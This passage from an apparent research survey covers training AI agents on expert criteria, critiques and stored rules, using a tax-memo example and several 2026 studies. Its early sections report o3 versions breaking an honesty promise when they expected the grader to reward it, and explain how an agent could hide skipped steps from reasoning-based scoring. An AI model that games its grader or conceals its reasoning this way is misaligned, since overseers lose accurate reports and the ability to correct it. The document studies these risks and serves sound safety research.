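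Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. They then gave both copies the same tasks, and any difference in behaviour showed how much each belief mattered. They avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict in preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

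They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could finish its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
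|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's style preferences more, such as which quotation marks to use. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the documents described conflicting preferences of two other parties, so the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more easily influenced by documents. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

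These results come from coding and honesty tests on an older model, and no study seems to have repeated them on a policy trained with expert criteria. The risk for such a policy might be greater, because a rubric makes the grader's checks easier to predict, or smaller, if the criteria cover most of what the expert wants.

Adding criteria may not stop the agent from seeking approval. If the accounting firm adds "opened every source it cites", the agent may start opening its sources but still guess the penalty because it expects nobody to check the arithmetic. An agent that correctly predicts every check gets full marks, so training won't correct the guessing. Unannounced checks by an accountant would help only if the agent couldn't predict them.

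### Criteria that score visible reasoning

A developer might try to catch such behaviour by scoring what the model writes while it works. Chen and colleagues explain that process-level criteria help find right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. But a model can satisfy a criterion about its written reasoning by changing what it writes instead of what it does.

Suppose the accounting firm takes off points whenever the tax agent's written reasoning mentions skipping a source. The agent can avoid the penalty by opening every source or by skipping sources without mentioning it. Both work equally well, so training may teach either one. A developer who read only the reasoning would see fewer mentions of skipped sources in both cases and couldn't tell which behavior the agent had learned.

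Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is an incomplete record. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied discussed their graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts from one set of tests but acted to please them in 39% to 42%. Penalising the discussion would probably have hidden more of it. Rewarding good reasoning carries a similar risk, because an agent that gets points for "explains why the source is reliable" can write a convincing explanation without having read the source.

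For the tax agent, the safer criteria concern actions that software records independently. The agent can meet "opened the filing instructions for an S corporation" only by opening them, although it may still ignore what they say. The accountant can also read the agent's reasoning to see why it gave the wrong deadline, then write a new criterion about the deadline or the source. If the reasoning earns no points, the agent has less incentive to hide its mistakes there.

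## How is the feedback used to change an agent's weights?

Before a developer can retrain an agent on feedback, someone has to work out which step of the run went wrong and whether the model was at fault. A score on a single criterion, with a reason given, makes this easier than an overall score. In two studies from 2026, agents improved after training on diagnoses of their own mistakes, but language models wrote the diagnoses. Where people gave the feedback, they mostly chose between replies or reacted to finished work, and did not score replies on separate criteria.

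### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the tax agent produced the memo with the wrong deadline in six steps:

1. It read the client's file, which says that the business is an S corporation.
2. It searched the IRS website for corporate filing deadlines.
3. It opened the instructions for Form 1120, the return for C corporations.
4. It opened the instructions for Form 7004, the extension form.
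5. It opened the rules on late-filing penalties.
6. It wrote the memo and gave April 15 as the deadline.

The agent first went wrong at step 3, and step 6 repeats the result. If the whole run gets one low score, GRPO makes all six steps less likely, including the good ones. The accountant's 0 for the deadline narrows the search to the steps that affect the date. The accountant's reason is that April 15 is the deadline for a C corporation, which points to step 3, where the agent first relied on the rules for C corporations. A developer can then correct that step and leave the others alone. Step-wise rubric rewards would help less here, because two agent runs may not line up step by step.

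However, the accountant's reason describes the memo, not the cause of the error. The model may have done what its instructions or tools led it to do. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's failures into five causes before any retraining. The table applies these categories to the tax agent.

| Cause | How it could produce the wrong deadline | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The search results list both forms, and the agent opens the wrong one. | The model's weights |
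| Instructions | The firm's guide says that every corporation files by April 15. | The guide |
| Tools | The search tool returns only documents about C corporations. | The search tool |
| Grader | The date is right, but the grader marks it wrong. | The grader |
| Infrastructure | The page with the right date fails to load. | The connection |

Retraining the model when the guide is wrong could teach it to ignore the guide, even after someone corrects the date. To find the cause of a failure, Jiang and colleagues replay it where they can, changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If correcting the guide alone makes the tax agent give the right date, the guide was the problem. When a replay doesn't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown. They have not reported how often their attributions are correct, and a wrong one would directly affect training.

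### Training on explanations of mistakes

Once someone has found the wrong step, the simplest remedy is to train the agent on the right action. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an explanation of the mistake helps. They developed their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), at the bank Capital One.

The agent first attempts each training task 16 times. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every step. It can see information that the agent can't, such as the reference actions for the task and the criteria for success. It is told to pass a step unless the step contains an error that affects the outcome. For each wrong step, it writes one first-person sentence about what was wrong, followed by the correct action.

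For step 3 of the tax agent's run, the training example would have three parts:

- the run so far, including the decision to open the Form 1120 instructions
- a message that flags this action as a mistake and asks the agent to explain it and act correctly
- the text for the agent to learn, such as "I opened the C corporation instructions, but the client is an S corporation", followed by the action that opens the right ones

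The agent also trains on the steps the reviewer approved, at a tenth of the weight. Nobody flags its mistakes after training, so it has to choose correctly the first time.

Zeng and colleagues compared four versions that use the same runs and the same reviews.

| Version | What the agent sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | The run up to the mistake | The correct action |
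| Correction only | The run, the mistake and the flag | The correct action |
| Critique only | The run, the mistake and the flag | The explanation |
| Full CAFT | The run, the mistake and the flag | The explanation and the correct action |

They trained four models on two kinds of task. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles airline and retail customers under a written policy, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product that meets a request. The figures below are the percentages of new tasks each agent completed.

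| Task and model | Full CAFT | Critique only | Correction only | Action distillation | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 24.5 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 42.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 | 47.8 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
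| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 42.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 53.1 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 24.3 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings. That consistency is more persuasive than the average gain of 8.4 points, much of which comes from Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop. The other seven gains average 5.6 points. Critiques alone also beat corrections alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, or 3.1 without Nemotron on WebShop.

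Training on critiques alone works surprisingly well, given that the agent never trains on the correct action for a flagged step. This may be partly because a good critique implies the correct action. An agent that learns to write "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" has more or less learned to select the color first. Zeng and colleagues leave a theory of why critiques help to future work.

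The reviewer's extra information mattered more than its detailed instructions. When the researchers withheld the reference actions and success criteria from the reviewer, full CAFT lost 7.5 points on average across the three smaller models on τ²-Bench. Two of the three did worse than with action distillation from a reviewer that had this information. A critique seems to help mainly when its writer knows what the task requires. An accountant has that knowledge for a tax memo, although no human wrote a critique in this study. Gemma 4 31B also improved when trained on critiques it wrote of its own runs using the extra information, gaining 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop.

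Imitating complete runs by the stronger model was less reliable. On WebShop, the smaller models' success rates ended up between 15% and 19%, well below their rates without training. They copied the stronger model's searching but not its decision to stop and buy, so they ran out of turns. On τ²-Bench, imitation was slightly better than CAFT for two models and worse for the third. These results support training an agent on its own mistakes, at least where imitation fails.

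A second round of CAFT, with new runs and new reviews, raised all four WebShop scores, by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench it helped the two smallest Gemma models and hurt the other two. In one test, CAFT was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-Bench, the Nemotron agent that began with CAFT scored about 5 points higher than those that began with imitation or with no extra training.

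The method would be expensive with human reviewers because they would have to judge every action. On WebShop alone, each model produces 1,600 runs of up to 30 actions from 100 training tasks.

### Repairing an agent that serves customers

Jiang and colleagues used far fewer corrections on an agent already in service. It answers customers of Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, in seven countries and regions. They wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in this role with a smaller model of their own, based on the open-weight Gemma 4 31B. They first trained the model on records of earlier conversations. It then served some of the customers, and they used its failures for five rounds of further training.

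Each round starts with an outside model that reads the agent's conversations around the clock, picks out suspicious ones and analyses what happened. An independent review then challenges each finding. Neither stage has access to which version of the agent handled the conversation or whether another system had already marked it as bad. A low customer rating isn't enough to confirm a failure, and unconfirmed cases are not used for training.

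The researchers then identify what caused the earliest error in a conversation. If it was a tool, they send the case to the engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later, because those later decisions were based on bad information.

When the model caused the failure, they cut the conversation at the model's first wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the smallest repair that fixes this decision, using only what the agent could have known at the time. In their example, a tool reports only that a courier has not picked up an order, and the agent tells the customer that the restaurant is still preparing it. The repair can remove this claim but can't replace it with a status that appeared later. Likewise, a repair to step 3 of the tax agent's run could have the agent open the right instructions but not state the March deadline, which it hasn't read yet. A separate check accepts or rejects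 each repair.

The last stage is self-distillation, in which the agent learns from a copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, sees the diagnosis and the repair. The agent being trained, called the student, sees only what it saw when it made the mistake. The student writes a new response, and at each token (a word or part of a word) the researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to the possible next tokens:

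loss = sum of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. The sum covers the 32 tokens with the highest q, and a negative total counts as zero.

As a simplified example, suppose one token decides what the tax agent does at step 3.

| Possible action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the C corporation instructions | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
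| Open the S corporation instructions | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Ask the client a question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The loss is 1.10, and training reduces it by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two models already agree and the loss is close to zero. The accountant's justification could be used in the same way as the diagnosis. The teacher would read it during training, and the agent would then have to work without it.

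To measure progress, Jiang and colleagues ran each version on the same 559 simulated cases and put the resulting conversations through the inspection process. They also compared its customer ratings with GPT-5.4's over the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Satisfied customers, compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the five rounds | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
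| After round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

Confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, less than half of GPT-5.4's rate. Nearly all of the drop came in the first and last rounds, and the count fell from 23 conversations to 11 in the last round. The inspection procedure that produces this score also selects failures for training, though from different conversations, so the agent may have learned partly to avoid what that procedure detects. Customer ratings are a more independent check. By that measure, the agent caught up with GPT-5.4 but did not clearly pass it, since the final 1.7-point lead could easily be chance. Engineers also changed the software around the model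 between versions, so the trend isn't due to training alone.

The researchers then tried other ways of training on the last round's repairs, each time starting from the same model and using the same training budget.

| Training method | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the repair | Training collapsed | |
| Prefer the repair to the mistake (DPO) | 15.1% | 1.88% |
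| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 1.97% |

After preference training, the agent passed almost every customer to a human in its first reply. Its failure rate was slightly lower than the self-distilled agent's only because it made hardly any decisions that could be wrong. A developer who tracked only confirmed failures would have chosen it over the self-distilled agent, even though it was useless.

This result against preference pairs is striking but narrow, because there were only 280 repairs and each pair contrasted two versions of one decision, not two complete outputs. The researchers argue that so few fixed texts can't keep the rest of the agent's behaviour stable, while in self-distillation the agent's own probabilities do. CAFT also trained on fixed texts, but without collapsing, perhaps because its training data included many steps that the agent had already got right. A preference method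 with similar safeguards might have done better.

People could write 280 repairs in about 126 hours at 27 minutes each, the rate in the 2023 programming study. Finding the failures is harder. If 4% of conversations contain one, an expert would have to read about 7,000 to find 280, and some of those failures would turn out to be the fault of a tool or an instruction. Using a model to find likely failures and experts to confirm and explain them might take less of the experts' time, but neither this study nor CAFT tested it.

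### Feedback from people as they work

At Airbnb, people gave the feedback while they served customers. The company's system searches a knowledge base, ranks the documents it finds and drafts replies for support staff to use or reject. In a pilot that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe, 40 support workers reviewed its suggestions on more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 cases a day each. For each case, they recorded four things:

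- which of two suggested replies was better, and by how much
- whether they used the reply, and why
- how relevant each document behind the reply was
- which documents or facts the system had missed

Because these are separate questions, much of the attribution happens during labelling. Judgements about documents train the search and ranking models, and judgements about replies train the model that writes them. If the support worker had only said which reply was better, a bad reply based on the wrong document would look the same as a bad reply based on the right one.

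The researchers compared the original system with two others. One was trained on the live annotations, and the other on annotations from Airbnb's older process, in which people labelled past cases in spreadsheets.

| Measure | Original system | Older annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
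| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live annotations gave the best result on every measure, but the older annotations had already produced about half or more of the improvement on most measures. The test cases also came from the live process, which may favour a system trained on live annotations. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%, and staff used the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often. Updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

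In a test on about 2,000 cases, reports of missing knowledge were the only type of feedback that was better when staff gave it during the conversation instead of afterwards. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the reports made during the conversation and 63.9% of those made afterwards.

This is the clearest example of human feedback on separate parts of a system. The model that drafts replies learned from preference pairs. In one comparison, training on all the clear preferences made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferences for replies that staff had actually used, citations became more accurate than the baseline's and some of the gain in helpfulness remained. The decision to use a reply therefore provided information that the preference did not. The main results include no similar test of the written reasons staff gave for that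 decision, so they don't show what those reasons add.

### Feedback inferred from replies

Software engineers also judge an agent's work in their replies to it, without filling in a form. An engineer who writes "no, revert it" has rejected the last change, and one who repeats a request in different words has probably been misunderstood. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative, quoted the words that supported the label, and recorded a reason for any rejection. It also recorded whether the rejection was fair, since an engineer can reject work that followed instructions.

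The dataset has 535,737 labelled rounds, each consisting of one message from the engineer and the assistant's complete response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually just move on to the next task. Of the negative labels, 56.6% were for errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% for misunderstanding the request.

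The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The baseline imitated every response equally. A second method gave responses with positive labels slightly more weight and those with negative labels slightly less. The third, called Span-KTO, gives each response a reward based on how much more likely it has become since training began:

reward = log-probability under the current model − log-probability under the original model

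Training raises this reward for responses with positive labels and lowers it for those with negative labels. The model continues to imitate the neutral ones.

Span-KTO scored highest on all five coding tests the team ran. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, it solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On an internal test, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions for its working environment, it scored 67.4%, barely ahead of the weighting method at 67.0%.

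Negative responses were still useful as training material. Averaged over three tests, plain imitation scored 41.8%. Giving negative responses no weight lowered this to 37.2%, and giving them four-fifths of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A likely reason is that one label covers everything the assistant did in response to a request. If it took 30 good steps and one bad one, the engineer's "no" applies to all 31. Unlike the accountant's reason, the label doesn't identify which step was bad.

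The engineers are specialists and gave their opinions at no extra cost, but they did not choose criteria or give scores, and a model interpreted their replies. The results support using natural reactions on a large scale, but they do not show how much training would improve if the engineers explained each verdict.

### One piece of feedback for each task

An engineer or a client usually reacts to one attempt and moves on. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, so a single verdict gives it nothing to compare. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, propose a way around this, which they call Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE):

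1. The agent saves a copy of its files before it starts, completes the task and receives a score with a written comment.
2. Later, it attempts the task seven more times in separate copies of the saved files.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric based on the task, the first attempt and the feedback.
4. The frozen copy scores the seven new attempts against that rubric, and the agent trains on them with GRPO.

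For the tax agent, one comment about the C corporation deadline could become a criterion used to sort seven new memos into those that meet it and those that don't, and the accountant would not have to read any of them.

This depends on a model's scores for the new attempts being good enough. The researchers show that an error common to all seven does no harm, because GRPO only compares them with one another. For the remaining errors, they prove that choosing the highest-scoring attempt gives a better expected result than making only one attempt if:

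expected quality of the best attempt − expected quality of one attempt > 2 × largest scoring error

Suppose a typical memo deserves a score of 0.5 and the best of seven deserves 0.7 on average. The extra attempts are sure to help if each score is off by less than 0.1, after removing any error that all the scores share. With larger errors, the extra attempts might not help.

Tan and colleagues tested SRE on a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks. On a 100-point scale, the agent trained with SRE averaged 10.7 points higher than an untrained copy over the research stream and 4.5 points higher over the office stream. A method that learned only from the single scored attempt gained 5.6 points on research and lost 0.4 on office work. SRE kept its advantage on 200 new tasks of each kind, scoring 41.2 against 37.0 on research and 46.8 against 44.5 on office work.

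The feedback itself contributed to the improvement, since the trained agent did worse on new research tasks when the model wrote its rubric from the task alone. In a shorter experiment, SRE still did better than this task-only version when 80% of the feedback was misleading, probably because SRE's rubric also drew on the task and the agent's first attempt.

All the feedback in these tests came from a simulated user that scored each attempt against hidden criteria, so its comments were probably more consistent and relevant than a busy client's. The method also needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat. A tax agent can write seven more memos in private, but a customer-service agent would need a simulator to practise issuing a refund.

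### Expert criteria for testing, model criteria for training

*ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses no user feedback. During training, a generator model writes all the tasks and criteria, a solver model attempts the tasks using tools such as web search and route planning, and GPT-5.2 grades the solver's runs against the criteria. Six specialists in travel planning and research writing also wrote criteria, but these were used only for testing.

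A run that meets a share s of its criteria earns:

reward = 0.8 × s + 0.2 if it meets every criterion

The solver receives a reward of 0.72 for meeting nine of ten criteria and 1 for meeting all ten. The generator has to use a tool before it writes criteria that depend on the tool's results, so that it can't require, for example, a train that doesn't exist. The generator receives the most reward for tasks on which the solver meets every criterion in four of eight attempts, and no extra reward for tasks that the solver always or never completes.

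The solver also gets written advice from GPT-5.2, which reads a group of the solver's attempts and notes what they missed. The solver then tries again with these notes in its prompt. If the notes raise the average reward by more than 0.05, training moves the solver's ordinary behaviour towards its behaviour with the notes, much as CARE does with its diagnoses. On travel tasks, the notes met this threshold in 72.1% of groups and clearly lowered the reward in 8.3%. The solver scored 59.9% on the expert travel tests with this selective use, 52.3% when training used the notes every time, and 51.8% without this stage. A developer could test an accountant's reasons in the same way, by checking whether the agent writes better memos with those reasons in its prompt.

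Over three rounds, a solver based on Qwen3.5-9B improved from 73.5% to 78.1% on the 100 research tests and from 47.0% to 59.9% on the 500 travel tests. These tests use the experts' criteria, which makes them more credible than tests that use the generator's own criteria. However, GPT-5.2 graded the solver in both training and testing, so the solver may have learned to suit this particular grader. On 50 responses from each set, GPT-5.2's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 82.3% of the time for research and 77.9% for travel.

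None of these six studies retrained an agent on human scores for separate criteria and compared the result with training on preference pairs that cost the same to collect. CARE compared self-distillation with preference training on the same material, but models wrote the diagnoses and the repairs. Airbnb's staff judged both replies and documents, but the two kinds of judgement trained different parts of the system.

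## When is feedback kept as instructions, and does it help a later agent?

Developers can also use expert feedback without retraining the agent, by storing it as rules, notes or a revised prompt for the agent to read. This takes few comments and is easy to undo, but it can't give the agent abilities that its model lacks. Stored rules can still help after a new agent replaces the old one, and so can the experts' criteria and reasons, if someone recorded them. Old scores are less useful because they describe outputs that the new agent may never produce.

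### Comments that become rules

*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a case study by the software company Databricks of its own product, gives the example of an agent that answers technical questions for a database company. The agent recommends the function weekofyear(), which works in several kinds of database but not in PostgreSQL, the kind the database company's users prefer. An expert comments that answers should work in PostgreSQL.

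The agent has to work out that the comment applies to every later question about database queries, but not to a question about drawing charts. Databricks stores all the comments and has the agent retrieve the relevant ones for each new question. The system also has to apply the comment in the right places, which here are both the document search and the written answer, since a search that ignored PostgreSQL could return the wrong instructions.

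Databricks tested the product on new questions about its own documentation. Four comments were enough to improve the answers. With 32, the score for following the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and the score for matching reference answers rose by 12 percentage points. However, the company wrote the comments from a list of expectations it had defined in advance, and AI judges scored the answers against the same expectations. The rise in the first score shows that the agent can apply a stated expectation to new questions, but not that an expert's everyday comments would cover what matters.

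A rule can also do harm if it applies too widely. Suppose an accountant says that one supplier's invoices don't need a purchase order, and the system stores a rule that accepts any invoice without one. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a Google Cloud framework designed to catch such mistakes. A language model turns the expert's comment into a rule, and a program then checks it:

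1. It confirms that the rule has a valid format.
2. It confirms that the rule matches the case that prompted the comment.
3. It looks for other stored cases that the rule would also match.

If the rule matches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows it, for example by adding the supplier's name. After three failed attempts, the expert sees the rule with a warning. No rule takes effect until an expert approves it. The rules correct the agent's output afterwards, and the system keeps the original beside the corrected version. Omran and colleagues show how to control such rules with a working version for invoices, but they give no accuracy results, so it is unclear how much the rules help.

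### Verdicts compared with corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an agent gains from a correction compared with a pass-or-fail result. They work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agent served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and after each attempt it could write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" to look up later. One version was told only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

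| Agent's model | No memory | Verdicts only | Verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The figures are average success rates over all four attempts. For Mistral Large, corrections added 6.7 points more than verdicts alone (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 11.1). Without memory, the model never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of those at least once with corrections, and 5 with verdicts alone. An agent can learn from a bare verdict to avoid a failed approach, but it still has to find one that works.

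The benchmark's program supplied the feedback, so it was never late or wrong, whereas an expert's might be. The agent also repeated the same tasks. By the end of the first round, its memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet its first attempts succeeded about as often as those of an agent with no memory. The rules helped when a similar case came up but did little for new kinds of cases.

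### Failed criteria that become instructions

Per-criterion feedback suits this approach because each failed criterion points to a missing or unclear instruction. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed ten scientific papers, given one vague line of instructions. An AI grader judged each review on ten yes/no criteria and explained its verdicts. A second model call then used the failed criteria and the explanations to rewrite the instructions once. The table shows the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

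| Instructions | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash | Graded by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 (0.44 to 0.51) | 0.58 (0.52 to 0.63) |
| Prepared by an expert | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.83) |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.78) |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.90) | Not tested |

Both graders gave the rewritten instructions a much higher score than the vague line. Neither found a clear difference between the rewritten instructions and the expert's. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat repeated reviews of one paper as independent. All the reviews covered the same ten papers, so the gain might be smaller on others.

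The rewritten instructions called for more detail, and the share of reviews that the grader judged concise fell from 100% to 50%. The model also invented details in 40% to 60% of its reviews, even though the rewritten instructions included checking the source.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback on separate criteria improves an agent's prompts more than a total score does. Their agent writes reports with citations. AI graders checked whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Another model read the agent's runs and the feedback, then rewrote the agent's prompts. When the feedback covered each criterion separately, the agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model received only the total score, the agent's score fell by 0.021.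 Each version ran only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is direct evidence that separate criteria can be more useful than a total score for rewriting prompts.

The main experiment shows why developers need to test such prompts on new topics. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best prompt but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was training questions and their answers, which didn't help the agent even on those same questions. On a smaller test, a version with only the general rules, such as "one claim per citation", kept a little over half of the gain.

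### Cost, reversibility and limits

Rewriting a prompt is cheap once the feedback exists. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method that reads stored trajectories once and produces new instructions for about $1.60. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reports spending $17.40 in total on six benchmarks, compared with $64.50 for GEPA, the method that Lumer and colleagues used. These figures don't include the cost of any expert's time.

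But new instructions can make every later run more expensive. In a small test by Lumer and colleagues, the new prompts led the agent to process 32% more text per question. Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *CRAFT* that prompts tuned for accuracy often grow long. Retraining costs more at the start, but the agent doesn't have to reread the lesson on every run.

Rules are also easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. In Agent Gym, a developer can switch off one rule or restore a backup of the whole set. Restoring an earlier version of the weights also removes everything else the agent has learned since. Omran and colleagues suggest building a rule into the agent itself once it applies very often, then retiring the separate rule. Their system doesn't yet do this automatically.

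The underlying model limits what instructions can achieve. Tablan and colleagues report that the best published models succeed on the bank tasks only about 40% of the time, even when their prompt contains the policy documents they need. Llama's invented details are another example of this limit. Similarly, putting rubrics in the prompt of Ye and Benton's graders recovered less of the possible gain than fine-tuning did.

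Retraining isn't always better, though. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small model on another task, using scores from an AI grader that applied criteria prepared by experts. The grading cost about $12. The model's score rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795, then fell to 0.629 as training continued. With a second grader, the gain at that peak was only 0.023, which could be chance. The tasks and models differ too much to compare this result with the rewritten instructions.

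### What a replacement agent can use

Rules are the simplest thing to pass on. Tablan and colleagues froze each model's memory of rules learned from corrections and gave it to the other model. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the bank tasks with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, more than the 17.0% it averaged while building its own. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules from the weaker Mistral Large. Both models were tested on the same 97 tasks that had produced the rules, so the test favours the transferred rules. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model did worse with borrowed memory than with none.

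Criteria and reasons are easier to reuse with a new agent than scores are, even when a company's policy changes. An expert's scores for the old agent's outputs can still help a developer check whether an AI grader agrees with the expert, but a grader that does well on those outputs may do worse on the new agent's. Even the psychiatrists' level of agreement varied with the model that wrote the response.

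Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks to return headphones 20 days after they arrived. An agent looks up the order, issues a refund and writes that the money will arrive "soon". An expert from the support team scores the run on three criteria. The shop then shortens the return period to 14 days, and the expert scores the same run again.

| Criterion | Under the 30-day policy | Under the 14-day policy |
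|---|---|---|
| Makes the right decision | Yes: 20 days is within the limit | No: 20 days is too late |
| Checks the delivery date first | Yes: it opened the order record | Yes: it opened the order record |
| Says when the money will arrive | No: "soon" is too vague | Doesn't apply: no refund is due |

The run met two of three criteria under the old policy and meets one of two under the new one. As with a change of weights, a total score or a preference alone wouldn't be enough to update the judgement.

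The two policies give different answers only for requests made 15 to 30 days after delivery, so the expert has to regrade only the old runs in that range. If 150 of 1,000 stored runs qualify, the expert regrades 150. A program can find them as long as the trajectories include the delivery dates.

The original scores can remain valid for training if the agent's prompt contained the 30-day policy. The refund was correct under that prompt, so the run still teaches the agent to follow the policy it is given. The scores become misleading if a developer puts the 14-day policy in the prompt without updating them.

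The expert's reasons also help with a new agent that writes quite different replies. The developer can turn "Soon is too vague" into the criterion "gives the date by which the money will arrive". The developer can also turn the case into a test in which the new agent handles the same request and a program checks that the agent issues no refund. If the policy changes again, the developer only has to update the expected result.

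### How quickly feedback goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence from Meta's social chat products. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies in successive batches. Meta then trained a series of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred. Random guessing would match their choice 50% of the time.

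| Data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model did much worse on comparisons collected less than a month later. Reward models that included the later batches in training scored well on them, so those batches weren't simply harder. Adding new data didn't reduce accuracy on the September batch, so the old comparisons didn't conflict with the new ones. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly unchanged. The chat models, the conversations and the product all changed over these months, so we can't tell from the table which change made the older feedback less useful. The comparisons also recorded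 overall preferences about how engaging a reply was. Scores on a criterion such as "checks the delivery date first" might stay useful longer, but this study didn't test that.

Meta also trained two chat models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. In a user test, engagement was 10.6% higher among people who used the first model. This supports training on recent conversations, although engagement is not the same as quality.

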